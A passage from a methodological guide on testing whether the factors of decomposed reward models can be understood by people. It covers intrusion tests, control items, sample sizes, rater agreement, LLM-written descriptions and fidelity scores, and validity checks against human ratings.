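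What raters see, and what testers need to match, depends on the decomposition:

| Decomposition | One item in the question | What to match |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, SARM, BNRM | A prompt and one answer | Length, layout and subject |
| WIMHF | A prompt and two answers, with more of the feature on the left | Difference in length, and subject |
| Expert mixtures, tested by routing weight | A prompt | Length and format, but not subject |
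| Expert mixtures, tested by contribution contrast | A prompt and two answers, with the expert's choice on the left | Difference in length, and subject |

A router often sends prompts to experts by subject, so matching the subject would remove the pattern that raters are supposed to find. Questions with pairs contain twelve answers, so they take twice as long to read. Testers may prefer four pairs per question, which raises the chance of guessing correctly to one in four.

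Matching can fail without anyone noticing. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports intrusion tests on a model that predicts protein structures, with a language model as the judge. Each question contained five stretches of protein with some amino acids highlighted. In four of them, the highlights marked where a feature was active. The fifth, the intruder, needed highlights too, or it would have been obvious.

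Highlighting the right number of positions at random often revealed the intruder. The genuine stretches all had a highlight at the centre and the intruder usually did not, so a program given only the highlight positions found the intruder 80.4% of the time. When Jedryszek and Crook copied the highlights from a real example instead, the program's accuracy fell to 20.4%, against 20% for guessing.

The same check works for reward factors. One program could pick the answer whose length is furthest from the median, and another could pick the answer whose prompt is least similar to the rest. If either is right much more often than one time in six, the questions need better matching.

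Even a real pattern may be simpler than the tester thinks. In the protein study, the judge picked the intruder correctly 34.3% of the time, while a rule that compared only the types of amino acid highlighted did so 36.3% of the time. On the 150 questions where the intruder had the same most common amino acid as the other stretches, the judge was right 15.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The features' examples did have something in common, but there was no evidence that the judge recognised anything beyond the type of amino acid.

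Raters might recognize a reward factor's examples by length or subject alone. Matching the compared examples on these traits prevents this, but it would also hide the pattern in factors that really do track length. Testers should therefore write both matched and unmatched questions for each factor. If raters succeed only on the unmatched ones, the factor's examples probably share little besides length or subject.

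### Sampling the factors and the examples

To make a claim about a typical factor, testers should discard factors that never activate or have zero weight, then sample the rest at random. *SPINE* (2017) did this in an early test of sparse word embeddings, which represent each word by a list of numbers. It drew 300 of the 1,000 dimensions at random, and crowdworkers answered an intrusion question for each.

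Testers could instead sample the factors that an overseer would meet most often. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for image models, testing the three features that mattered most to the model's decision on each of 559 images. For a reward model, testers could draw random pairs of answers and take the three factors that contribute most to each difference in reward. The two kinds of sample can give different results, so testers should choose between them before they see any data.

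Whoever runs the test also has to choose which of a factor's examples to show. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) served as their own test subjects for 56 autoencoder features of a small language model. In each question, they had to pick out the one short passage that did not activate the feature from four that did. Those four came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so some questions contained only weak examples. The two researchers were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the top of the range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

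These figures may be somewhat high. Paulo and Belrose highlighted random words in the intruders, which could have revealed some of them, as the random highlights did in the protein study. They also knew the method well. Dasgupta, Poulis and Tosh (2019) faced a similar problem in *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words*, where five doctoral students built topics by hand and then took an intrusion test. The test also included topics that other students had built. The students still did better on these than on automatically built topics, which makes it less likely that they succeeded only by remembering their own choices.

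*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest experiment of this kind. It tested 767 units (internal channels of a network) from nine image models on more than 1,900 crowdworkers. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine at the opposite extreme, then chose which of two new images activated it more. When all the images were extreme examples, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they did much worse on weaker examples.

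For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues then took the new images from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, even though these were still unusually strong examples. It did not reliably stay high for the units that people had understood best in the easy version.

Accuracy fell less on weaker examples for the features of Paulo and Belrose, and it stayed above 75% even on weak examples for the features with the highest overall accuracy. One possible reason is that their raters always compared passages of similar strength, while the participants of Zimmermann and colleagues learned each unit from extreme images and had to apply what they had learned to less extreme ones. An overseer who studies a factor's ten highest-scoring answers and then reads ordinary ones has to do the same.

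Testers can include two kinds of question. In some, all five answers come from the same part of the factor's range, which is sometimes the middle. In others, raters see five answers from the top of the range and then choose which of two new answers, one from the middle and one from the bottom, fits better with them.

What a factor's examples have in common may also change with the factor's strength. Paulo and Belrose asked a language model to pick out a weak example of a feature from among four strong ones. It succeeded 51% of the time, so weak examples often looked different from strong ones. Even if raters do well throughout a factor's range, testers should ask them what the examples had in common at each strength, because the strongest answers might be refusals and the middling ones merely polite.

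### Control items

The accuracy expected from guessing is a poor baseline on its own, because people may find intruders for reasons unrelated to the factor. Colin and colleagues showed this by taking the task of Zimmermann and colleagues and replacing the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about a unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. People could still look at the images that activated the unit least and rule out the answer that resembled them.

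Comparing each model with its own baseline changed which one came out ahead. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, but ViT-B/32 was about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. Two reward decompositions could also have different baselines, if one has more striking factors from which to draw intruders.

Testers can measure this baseline with questions whose examples have no factor in common. Each question contains five answers that each score high on a different factor, plus an intruder chosen in the usual way. Raters should pick the intruder one time in six. If they pick it 30% of the time, the intruders stand out even without a shared factor, and raters need to do better than 30% on a real factor's questions.

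Another control replaces the factors with random directions. The tester multiplies the model's internal summary of each answer by a list of random weights and treats the result as a factor score. For BNRM, a random non-negative mixture of the existing factor scores would also work. Raters may do quite well on these, because answers that are extreme in any direction could share a format or a subject. If raters do no better on the real factors, the decomposition has not made the reward easier to understand.

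Questions with a known answer, such as five refusals and a recipe, help check the judge here, as they do in tests of topic models. In Jedryszek and Crook's study, the judge initially found the intruder in only 17% of questions about features known to detect a single amino acid. The low score came from limiting the judge to 16 tokens per answer. With 512 tokens, it was right 97% of the time.

When the participants are people, easy questions mostly identify those who are not paying attention. Zimmermann and colleagues mixed five easy questions into every 40 real ones and excluded anyone who missed more than one of the easy ones. They also excluded people who finished too quickly, took too long or nearly always chose the option in the same position. Only 76,000 of 133,310 responses passed all the checks, so testers should recruit more people than they need. They should also set the exclusion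 rules beforehand.

### Asking people to rate the examples

Testers can instead show people ten high-scoring examples and ask them to rate how much the examples have in common, from 1 to 5. This takes less preparation than an intrusion question, and a badly chosen intruder can't spoil the result. Raters can also report partial coherence, such as by giving a 3 or 4 if seven of the ten answers are refusals. An intrusion question about the same answers may be easy or impossible, depending on which of them it includes.

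The drawback is that ratings have no right answer. A rater may give a 5 because all ten answers are about cooking, when the factor tracks something else. People also use the scale differently, and some may give at least a 3 to anything. Incoherent control sets help here too, by showing how raters score examples that share nothing.

People's impressions of how well they understand a feature can be misleading. Colin and colleagues had participants describe features of six image models and rate their own confidence. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, but their descriptions of its features agreed with one another less than for any other model. In a separate task, people were also worst at pointing to where DINOv2's features occurred in a new image. Zimmermann and colleagues did find that confident answers were usually more accurate than hesitant ones when participants saw real images.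 Confidence may therefore help identify doubtful answers within a test, but it is a poor basis for ranking models.

Comparisons avoid some of the problems with scales. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), crowdworkers answered 1,000 questions comparing two sets of images that activated different features. Their answers agreed with an automatic score 55.7% of the time when the two sets had almost the same score, and 93.5% of the time when the scores were far apart. A tester could show the top answers for two reward factors side by side and ask which set of answers has more in common. This ranks the factors, but even the highest-ranked ones may not be understandable.

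Intrusion tests are better evidence than ratings that people can see a pattern, so they should be the main test. When raters fail the intrusion test for a factor, ratings can help show whether the factor has no pattern or has one with a few exceptions.

### The human ratings of mixture experts

The main published test of reward factors with human raters is by Wang and colleagues. They compared their mixture model, which concentrates each prompt on a few experts, with two mixtures trained in more conventional ways. They picked five of each model's 20 experts at random and showed five annotators the ten prompts that the router sent most strongly to each expert. The annotators, who all had at least a master's degree in computer science, linguistics or computational linguistics, rated the coherence of each set of prompts from 1 (the prompts seemed unrelated) to 5 (they clearly reflected one concept).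 They then read a language model's description of the expert and rated its quality, also from 1 to 5.

The sparse mixture had the highest average on both scales. Its advantage over each of the other models was statistically significant for coherence ($p < 0.05$ in a paired t-test) but not for description quality. Agreement between annotators was fair to moderate.

The result is plausible, particularly because the other two mixtures spread prompts almost evenly over their experts in an earlier experiment, so their top prompts would hardly differ from the rest. It is less certain that the result would hold for a different sample of experts. Suppose the coherence of experts within a model has a standard deviation of 1 point (an invented figure). With five experts per model, the difference between two models' averages would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, however many people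 rated the experts.

A paired test may not account for this uncertainty. An expert in one model has no natural counterpart in another, so the obvious pairs are the same annotator's average ratings of the two models. A test on those pairs would show that similar annotators would probably prefer the same five experts, but not that they would prefer five others from the same model.

Rating all 60 experts would have solved this and taken little time. Each annotator spent about 20 minutes rating 15 experts, or 80 seconds per expert, so rating all 60 would have taken about 80 minutes.

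The ratings also leave out some of what an overseer needs to see, including the experts' preferences, because annotators saw only the top prompts, without middling ones or answers. Wang and colleagues left SARM and WIMHF out of the human study because those methods' features are interpreted differently, so there is no evidence from people on whether mixture experts are more readable than autoencoder features. An intrusion test could compare them, since the chance level is the same for prompts, answers and pairs, but it would need control items to check whether one format is easier than another.

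### How many factors and raters to use

Suppose that raters find the intruder 70% of the time with one decomposition and 80% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs the following number of independent judgements for each method:

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 293$$

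Here $p_1 = 0.7$, $p_2 = 0.8$ and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.75.

But judgements of the same factor are correlated. If one rater finds a factor easy, the next probably will too, so a second judgement of it adds less information than a judgement of a new factor. With $m$ raters per factor and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the test needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many judgements as it would if they were independent. For 15 raters and a correlation of 0.2, that is 3.8 times as many, which makes 1,113 judgements, or about 74 factors, per method.

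| Raters per factor | Judgements per method | Factors per method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 293 | 293 |
| 5 | 527 | 105 |
| 15 | 1,113 | 74 |
| 30 | 1,992 | 66 |

Using 30 raters per factor instead of 15 almost doubles the raters' total work and reduces the number of factors needed by only eight. Even with unlimited raters, the test would need about 59 factors. Using five raters per factor instead of 15 halves the work but requires 31 more factors. This is usually a good trade because a program can assemble the questions. Fifteen raters per factor are worthwhile when the tester also wants a result for each factor.

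The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and testers should estimate it in a pilot study. A correlation of 0.2 would mean that the factors' true success rates vary around 75% with a standard deviation of about 19 points. The features Paulo and Belrose tested seem to have varied more. With a correlation of 0.4, the test would need about 129 factors with 15 raters each.

Colin and colleagues checked how much extra features help, using data on 80 units of DINOv2. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from the data and compared the model's average score in each with its average in the full set. The average varied by 0.014 with 30 units and by 0.006 with 60, though the second figure is probably too low because any 60 of the 80 units include most of the full set. The average varied by 0.028 when they kept all 80 units but used only three answers about a single image for each unit.

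Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that they needed a similar number of units, 86 per model, for a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points at a stricter significance level of 1%. They used 84 so that the trials would divide evenly among participants. They chose 30 participants per unit because they also wanted a reasonable estimate for each unit.

Some decompositions have fewer than 74 factors. ArmoRM has 19, and the mixtures of Wang and colleagues have 20 experts. In such cases, testers should include every factor. This removes the uncertainty from sampling factors, so extra raters become useful again. With 20 experts, 15 raters for each would give 300 judgements, enough for the example above. The conclusion would apply only to that trained model, but a claim about the training method would need several training runs.

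### Agreement between raters

Raters' mistakes are also informative. If six of 15 raters find the intruder and the other nine all pick the same wrong answer, those nine probably see a pattern that this answer does not fit. The tester should read that example, because it may be an exception to an otherwise clear factor. If the nine are spread over all five wrong answers, they probably see no pattern. Using several different questions per factor makes it easier to tell a bad factor from one bad question. Zimmermann and colleagues gave each question to only three people and showed the others different images.

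For ratings, the usual measure is a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The study by Wang and colleagues reported "fair to moderate" agreement, which by a common convention means a kappa between about 0.2 and 0.6. This is low for a single rater, but averages over several raters are more reliable. If two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.4, the averages of two groups of five would correlate at about 0.77, and those of two groups of 15 at about 0.91. A reliable average does not mean that each overseer will understand the factor, so testers should also report the agreement between individuals.

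Paulo and Belrose found much closer agreement in their intrusion test, where the two raters' accuracies across 40 features had a correlation of 0.87. But each feature had only three to five questions, so some of this correlation may have come from differences in difficulty between the questions rather than between the features.

### Testing many factors at once

With 15 raters, a factor passes the test at the 5% significance level if at least six of them find the intruder. Raters who are only guessing will do this 2.7% of the time, so if a tester tries 74 meaningless factors, about two will pass.

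Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false pass below 5%. For each factor, the tester calculates the probability of scoring at least as well by guessing. The tester then compares the lowest probability with 0.05/74, the next lowest with 0.05/73, and so on until one is too high. The first factor would need nine correct answers out of 15 to pass. Zimmermann and colleagues used this correction to compare their nine models, and most of the differences were not significant.

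Holm's method is stricter than necessary for a list of readable factors, where a few errors do little harm. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false passes on the list to 5%. With 74 factors, a factor with six correct answers would pass if at least 41 factors had six or more. The tester doesn't need a correction for a single factor chosen beforehand, such as one for unsafe requests.

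All these thresholds assume that raters who don't see what the examples have in common are right one time in six. If raters find 30% of the intruders in incoherent control questions, a factor needs nine correct answers even before any correction.

Testing every factor of a large model may cost too much. At four minutes per question and $15 an hour, 15 judgements for each of BNRM's 1,024 factors would cost about $15,000. A language model can screen the factors first. In the study by Paulo and Belrose, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated at 0.84 with that of people on the same features. A score that needs less compute, based on how similar the examples' embeddings were, reached only 0.48, partly because it could not isolate the words that activated a feature. For image models, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces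 an automatic score that correlates well with the earlier human results.

After such a screening, people should test some of the factors that the language model rejected as well as those it accepted. Otherwise, the screening would exclude patterns that an overseer can see but the language model cannot.

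## Writing descriptions of factors and scoring them

If raters can find the intruder, a factor's examples have something visible in common, and an overseer then needs a description of it. People could write the descriptions, but a SARM model can have 65,536 features, so developers usually use language models instead. EleutherAI, a research group that builds tools for this, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on which language model wrote the descriptions. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Testers still have to check whether the descriptions are right.

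### From examples to a phrase

WIMHF's procedure is a good one to follow, because Movva and colleagues published their prompts and settings.

1. **Collect examples.** For each feature, they draw five pairs of answers from the top 5% of its values.
2. **Propose a phrase.** GPT-5 reads the five pairs and writes a short phrase for what sets the first answer apart from the second. They repeat this with different pairs until they have five candidate phrases.
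3. **Apply the phrase to new pairs.** A second language model, GPT-5-mini, acts as the judge. For each of 300 pairs, it decides whether the phrase fits the first answer better (+1), the second (−1) or neither (0).
4. **Compute the fidelity.** Description fidelity is the correlation between the judge's decisions and the feature's values. They keep the phrase with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if even this correlation is not statistically significant.

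The prompt in step 2 tells GPT-5 that the answers in every pair "differ along a single feature axis" and asks for exactly one description. GPT-5 therefore writes a description even for a feature without any pattern, and only the later steps can reject it. Testers could let the language model reply that it sees no pattern, as Doogan and Buntine let their experts write "NA".

Some developers reuse existing descriptions instead of writing new ones. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from the features of an existing autoencoder and takes their descriptions from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue. Of the ten most prominent features for telling truthful answers from false ones, four had descriptions directly related to judging whether a statement is correct, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks". A reused description needs a new fidelity test on the kind of answers the reward model scores, because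 its writer may have seen different text.

### A fidelity calculation with ten answers

In this invented example, a language model reads a factor's three highest-scoring answers and describes the factor as "refuses the request". A judge then checks ten answers against this description and a rival one, marking a 1 wherever a description applies.

| Factor score | Answer | "Refuses the request" | "Apologises" |
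|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Apologises and refuses to explain lock-picking | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Apologises and refuses to write an insult | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Apologises and refuses to suggest a drug dose | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Apologises for a wrong date and corrects it | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Apologises for a confusing example and gives a better one | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Apologises for misreading a question and answers it | 0 | 1 |
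| 4 | Apologises for a broken link and gives a new one | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Bluntly refuses to write a computer virus | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Bluntly refuses to forge a letter | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Gives a pancake recipe | 0 | 0 |

With $z_i$ for the factor scores and $a_i$ for the judge's decisions, the fidelity is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)(a_i - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2 \, \sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}}$$

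The average factor score is 5.5, and the squared differences from it add up to 82.5. "Refuses the request" applies to five of the ten answers, so its correlation with the factor scores is $4.5/\sqrt{82.5 \times 2.5} = 0.31$. "Apologises" applies to seven, and its correlation is $10.5/\sqrt{82.5 \times 2.1} = 0.80$.

Both descriptions fit all of the top three answers, so those answers alone can't show which description is better. The four helpful apologies and the two blunt refusals show that the factor tracks apologies.

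A fidelity of 0.80 is also close to the maximum possible here. The factor scores take ten different values but the judge can only answer yes or no, so even the best decisions, yes for the top five answers and no for the rest, would reach only 0.87.

### Which answers the judge should see

According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to test a description is to ask people whether it fits the highest-scoring examples. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects that this measures only recall, the share of high-scoring examples that the description covers. A description as vague as "is a reply to a user" would have perfect recall for every factor in a reward model. The paper instead recommends measuring the correlation, over all inputs, between whether the description fits an input and how high that input scores.

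WIMHF's fidelity only partly addresses this objection. Movva and colleagues draw the 300 pairs from the feature's whole range of non-zero values, so a phrase that fits only the extreme values will score badly. But they leave out pairs where the feature is zero, which are usually more than three-quarters of the data, so a phrase could fit thousands of those pairs without losing fidelity.

Their published lists suggest this is a real problem. In the Reddit data, one feature is described as "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" and raises an answer's predicted win rate by 29 points. Another is described as "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" and lowers it by 10 points. Most long explanations would fit both descriptions, so an overseer could not tell from them which feature is active, or even whether it counts for or against the answer.

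Adding inactive examples solves this only if testers account for how common they are. Suppose a description fits 90% of the answers in which a factor is active and 10% of the others. In a test with 50 answers of each kind, the judge will be right 90% of the time. But if the factor is active in only 1% of ordinary answers, it will be inactive in about 11 out of 12 answers that fit the description. Testers therefore need both a sample that covers the factor's full range evenly and a random sample that shows how often the description would mislead an overseer in practice.

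### WIMHF's fidelity scores

In the version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder with two simpler ways to split up the same embedding differences. One uses the 32 numbers in the embedding that vary most, and the other uses the first 32 principal components. They used the same description and scoring steps for all three methods and averaged the results over seven preference datasets.

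| Decomposition | Mean fidelity | Features kept, out of 32 | Kept and distinct from one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Most variable embedding numbers | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

This is good evidence that the autoencoder's features are easier to describe, since the writer and the judge were the same throughout. But a fidelity of 0.33 is still modest, because it means the judge's decisions account for only 11% of the variation in a feature's values. If those values followed a normal distribution, a judge who always picked the right answer in the pair would reach a fidelity of about 0.80.

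Movva and colleagues call the features they keep "high-fidelity", but their criterion is statistical significance. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to meet it. Developers who want overseers to rely on a description should also set a minimum fidelity.

The reported fidelity also seems to be the winning phrase's score from the comparison of the five candidates, which makes it slightly too high. For a feature with no pattern, picking the best of five would raise the average fidelity from 0 to at most about 0.07. Scoring the winning phrase on 300 new pairs would remove this bias. The bias cannot explain the autoencoder's lead, because all three decompositions benefited from it.

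A feature can be meaningful even if its fidelity score is low. Movva and colleagues point out that the score depends on the feature, the phrase and the judge together. Testers could run an intrusion test on some of the discarded features. If people find the intruders, the problem was the phrase or the judge.

The paper gives two different figures for the share of features that are both well described and distinct. In the comparison above, the share is 18.0 out of 32, or 56%. In a passage on how many features to use, it is 39.3% of the same 32 features, or about 12.6. Both figures are averages over the seven datasets, and the paper describes the criterion in nearly the same words each time. Averaging cannot explain the gap, because every dataset has 32 features.

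Movva and colleagues added both figures after the paper's first version, in October 2025, and do not explain the difference. They may have used different cut-offs for when two descriptions mean the same thing, or taken the figures from separate training runs. Separate runs seem more likely, because the paper's full lists contain 160 kept features, or 22.9 per dataset, while the comparison has 19.6. The autoencoder's lead over the simpler methods is probably large enough to hold in either case, but an overseer should expect between 13 and 18 distinct features per dataset.

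### WIMHF's other evidence

WIMHF's features predict people's choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they average 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. This is evidence for the features but not for the accuracy of their descriptions. The predictions use only the features' values, so they would be just as good if every description were wrong.

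An older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, avoids this gap between features and descriptions. A language model reads the answer pairs and proposes principles, and a judge then decides which answer in each pair fits each principle better. Those decisions are the feature's values, so the description is accurate by construction, at least according to that judge. But the principles may miss what drives people's choices. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from each method on five datasets and used them together to predict those choices. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 34 contributed significantly, compared with 21 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI.

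A more direct test compares the descriptions with annotators' own explanations. In the Community Alignment dataset, some annotators explained why they preferred an answer, and WIMHF did not use these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the four features active for that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when it checked four random inactive features instead.

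The control makes this the most convincing part of the validation, although four features give four chances to match. If each feature matched independently, the rates for a single feature would be about 21% and 10%. The judge also ignored direction, so "does not discuss AI" would match a comment from someone who liked the discussion of AI. And the control is fairly easy to beat, because people have little reason to comment on a quality that hardly differs between the two answers. A harder control would use active features from another pair on the same subject.

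Three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features. They judged, yes or no, whether each description was clear enough to easily tell if an answer fitted it, and whether it helped them understand what people prefer. By majority vote, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful.

The first result is weaker than it sounds, partly because of how Movva and colleagues selected the features. They took the ten features with the strongest effect on people's choices in each of the five datasets, out of 160 in total, then removed three that added nothing significant to the others. Features with strong effects tend to have simple descriptions, such as "uses narrative prose, not lists". They probably never saw the feature described as "emphasizes a broad, multifaceted approach without singling out any element", because its effect was small.

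There were also no control items, such as deliberately vague phrases or descriptions that had failed the fidelity test, so nobody knows whether the researchers would have rejected anything. The question about clarity concerns only the wording, so shuffling the 47 descriptions among the features would presumably not have changed the ratings.

A perfect score also cannot show which features are clearer than others, whether ratings rise with fidelity, or whether another method would do worse. Because each result is a majority vote, one researcher in three could have disagreed about every feature. Movva and colleagues fairly describe the exercise as a basic "sniff test". The result for helpfulness is more informative because six features failed.

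### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

A fidelity score is useful only if meaningless factors score low. Gerasimov and colleagues found with GPT-2 that automatic tests can give high scores to features of a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this problem.

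They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then read passages with some words marked and used the description to decide whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. The random copies scored about as well as the trained models, especially at the larger sizes.

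The test could still detect a complete lack of pattern. In one control, Heap and colleagues replaced the network's input for each word with new random noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell to roughly chance level.

A network with random weights still responds to the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find features for single words. These features, such as one for "small" and another for "tasks", are easy to describe. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, but not in the random copies. Some descriptions were also poor. Llama described one feature from a random network as nouns for people or things with authority over something, although its top examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

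Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers considered the findings valid but partly a product of the scoring method, according to a comment on *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim that average scores cannot show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that autoencoders learn nothing from them. They also cite an earlier study in which such scores did separate trained from random models, though those models had only one layer.

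*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. One version kept the vector that each feature adds to the rebuilt state close to its random starting value, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A judge given descriptions of these features predicted with 88% accuracy whether a passage would activate a feature, compared with 90% for ordinary autoencoders.

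This is less damning than it appears, because the encoder, which determines when a feature activates, could still learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 70%. The score was therefore sensitive to random feature activity, but the difference in the decoder barely affected it.

Both studies tested features that activate on words. Many reward factors score whole answers, but they could have the same problem with stock phrases and bulleted lists, which are just as easy to describe. Three controls would help:

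- **Swapped descriptions.** Give each factor the description of another. Fidelity should fall to about zero, and if it doesn't, the descriptions are too general.
- **Random directions.** Describe and score random mixtures of the model's internal numbers, as in the control for intrusion tests.
- **Shuffled preferences.** Train a reward model on randomly assigned choices and decompose it. If its factors have equally high fidelity, the score reflects how answers differ, and says nothing about what the real reward model learned from people.

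The last control would not be useful for WIMHF, because its autoencoder does not use the choices. WIMHF's simpler decompositions are closer to the second control, and their lower scores show that its fidelity measure does not give everything the same score.

### Language-model judges compared with people

The newest studies mostly find that language models apply descriptions much as people do. In *From Input to Output*, the automatic scores of 40 features had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the ratings of two researchers. The system made the same pass-or-fail decision as one researcher for 95% of features and as the other for 92.5%. But the sample deliberately included features with low and high scores, which are easier to agree on.

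Switching to another AI judge caused more disagreement. On a larger set of 250 features, the original judge (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and GPT-5.6 Sol made the same pass-or-fail decision on this score only 80.4% of the time.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) tested a judge that describes how a language model's output changes when researchers strengthen a feature, then lists the outputs that show the change. A person labelled 191 outputs without seeing the judge's decisions. The person agreed with 90% of the judge's positive decisions, and the judge found 98% of the outputs the person had marked as showing the change. Two people agreed with each other 93% of the time. Because the person used the judge's own description of the change, the test shows that the judge applied its description as a person would, but not that a person would have described the change the same way.

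High agreement on single decisions can also hide disagreement about factors. In *C²R*, GPT-5-mini's predictions almost always matched people's, but the scores the two gave to features had a correlation of only 0.74. One possible reason is that most predictions were easy, and the few disagreements fell on the features that were hardest to describe.

A language model may also do well without using the description. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines tests in which a language model reads an explanation of another model and predicts that model's outputs. The predictors often solved the task themselves, so explanations made little difference. An earlier method hid the category names to prevent this. With the names hidden, an explanation that only revealed which category each hidden label stood for beat the other explanations of the same type, although it contained no information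 about the model.

A judge who has to predict a factor's score could take shortcuts, such as assuming that any unusual answer will score high. Asking the judge only whether a description applies to the answer makes this less likely. Testers can measure how much the judge relies on shortcuts by giving no description, or the wrong one, and checking how far the judge's accuracy falls.

### When an AI judge is enough

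An AI judge can choose between candidate phrases, rank thousands of factors and discard descriptions with a fidelity near zero. It is suited to these tasks if it gives the controls low scores, a judge from another developer mostly agrees with it, and its scores have matched people's scores on a sample of the same kind of factor.

People need to check any description that supports a claim about what overseers understand. They should also check every factor that two AI judges disagree about, and every factor where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as one for unsafe requests.

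This matters especially when the writer and the judge are related, as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini are in WIMHF, because they may share an interpretation of a phrase that people don't share. One feature that passed WIMHF's test is described as "prioritizes self-directed/inclusive solutions over transparency & accountability mechanisms". GPT-5-mini applied this phrase consistently enough to produce a significant correlation, but two people might well disagree about which answers it fits.

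To compare the judge with people, testers could sample 40 factors that range from low to high fidelity and have three people apply each description to 20 answers. At 40 seconds per answer and $15 an hour, this would cost about $400. Twenty answers are too few to measure a single factor's fidelity, since the margin of error would be about 0.4 either way, but testers could use all 2,400 decisions to measure how closely the judge agrees with people. For a safety factor, 300 answers would reduce the margin to about 0.1 and cost $50 per person.

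People should read some of the examples as well as the description. In the Community Alignment data, answers that emphasise sustainability have a predicted win rate 34 points lower than answers that do not. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the answers had brought up sustainability in reply to people who wanted ideas for a formal outfit or help building a website, so the annotators were probably objecting to irrelevance. An overseer who saw only the description might conclude that the annotators disliked environmentalism, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A fidelity test could not have prevented this mistake, because the description was accurate.

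## Testing whether a factor does what its description says

Heads whose names were chosen before training, such as ArmoRM's, still need to be tested. An overseer knows roughly what "honesty" means without reading any examples, but the name only describes what the developers wanted the head to measure. On new answers, the head's output may depend more on length, tone or general quality than on honesty.

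### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that any measure of a trait should correlate strongly with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and less strongly with measures of different traits (discriminant validity). They advised researchers to measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table.

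To test a reward head this way, testers need new answers that people have rated for several qualities. In this invented example, they compare two heads with people's ratings and with word count:

| | Honesty ratings | Helpfulness ratings | Word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honesty" head | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| "Helpfulness" head | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

The helpfulness head passes because it correlates most strongly with helpfulness ratings. The honesty head fails because it correlates much more strongly with length than with honesty ratings, although the latter correlation, 0.41, might look respectable alone.

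Length may even account for most of the 0.41. Suppose people also tend to give longer answers higher honesty ratings, with a correlation of 0.50. The partial correlation estimates how well the head's output $H$ would match the ratings $R$ if word count $L$ did not vary:

$$r_{HR \cdot L} = \frac{r_{HR} - r_{HL}\, r_{RL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{HL}^2)(1 - r_{RL}^2)}} = \frac{0.41 - 0.63 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.63^2)(1 - 0.50^2)}} = 0.14$$

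Among answers of equal length, this head can hardly tell honest ones from dishonest ones.

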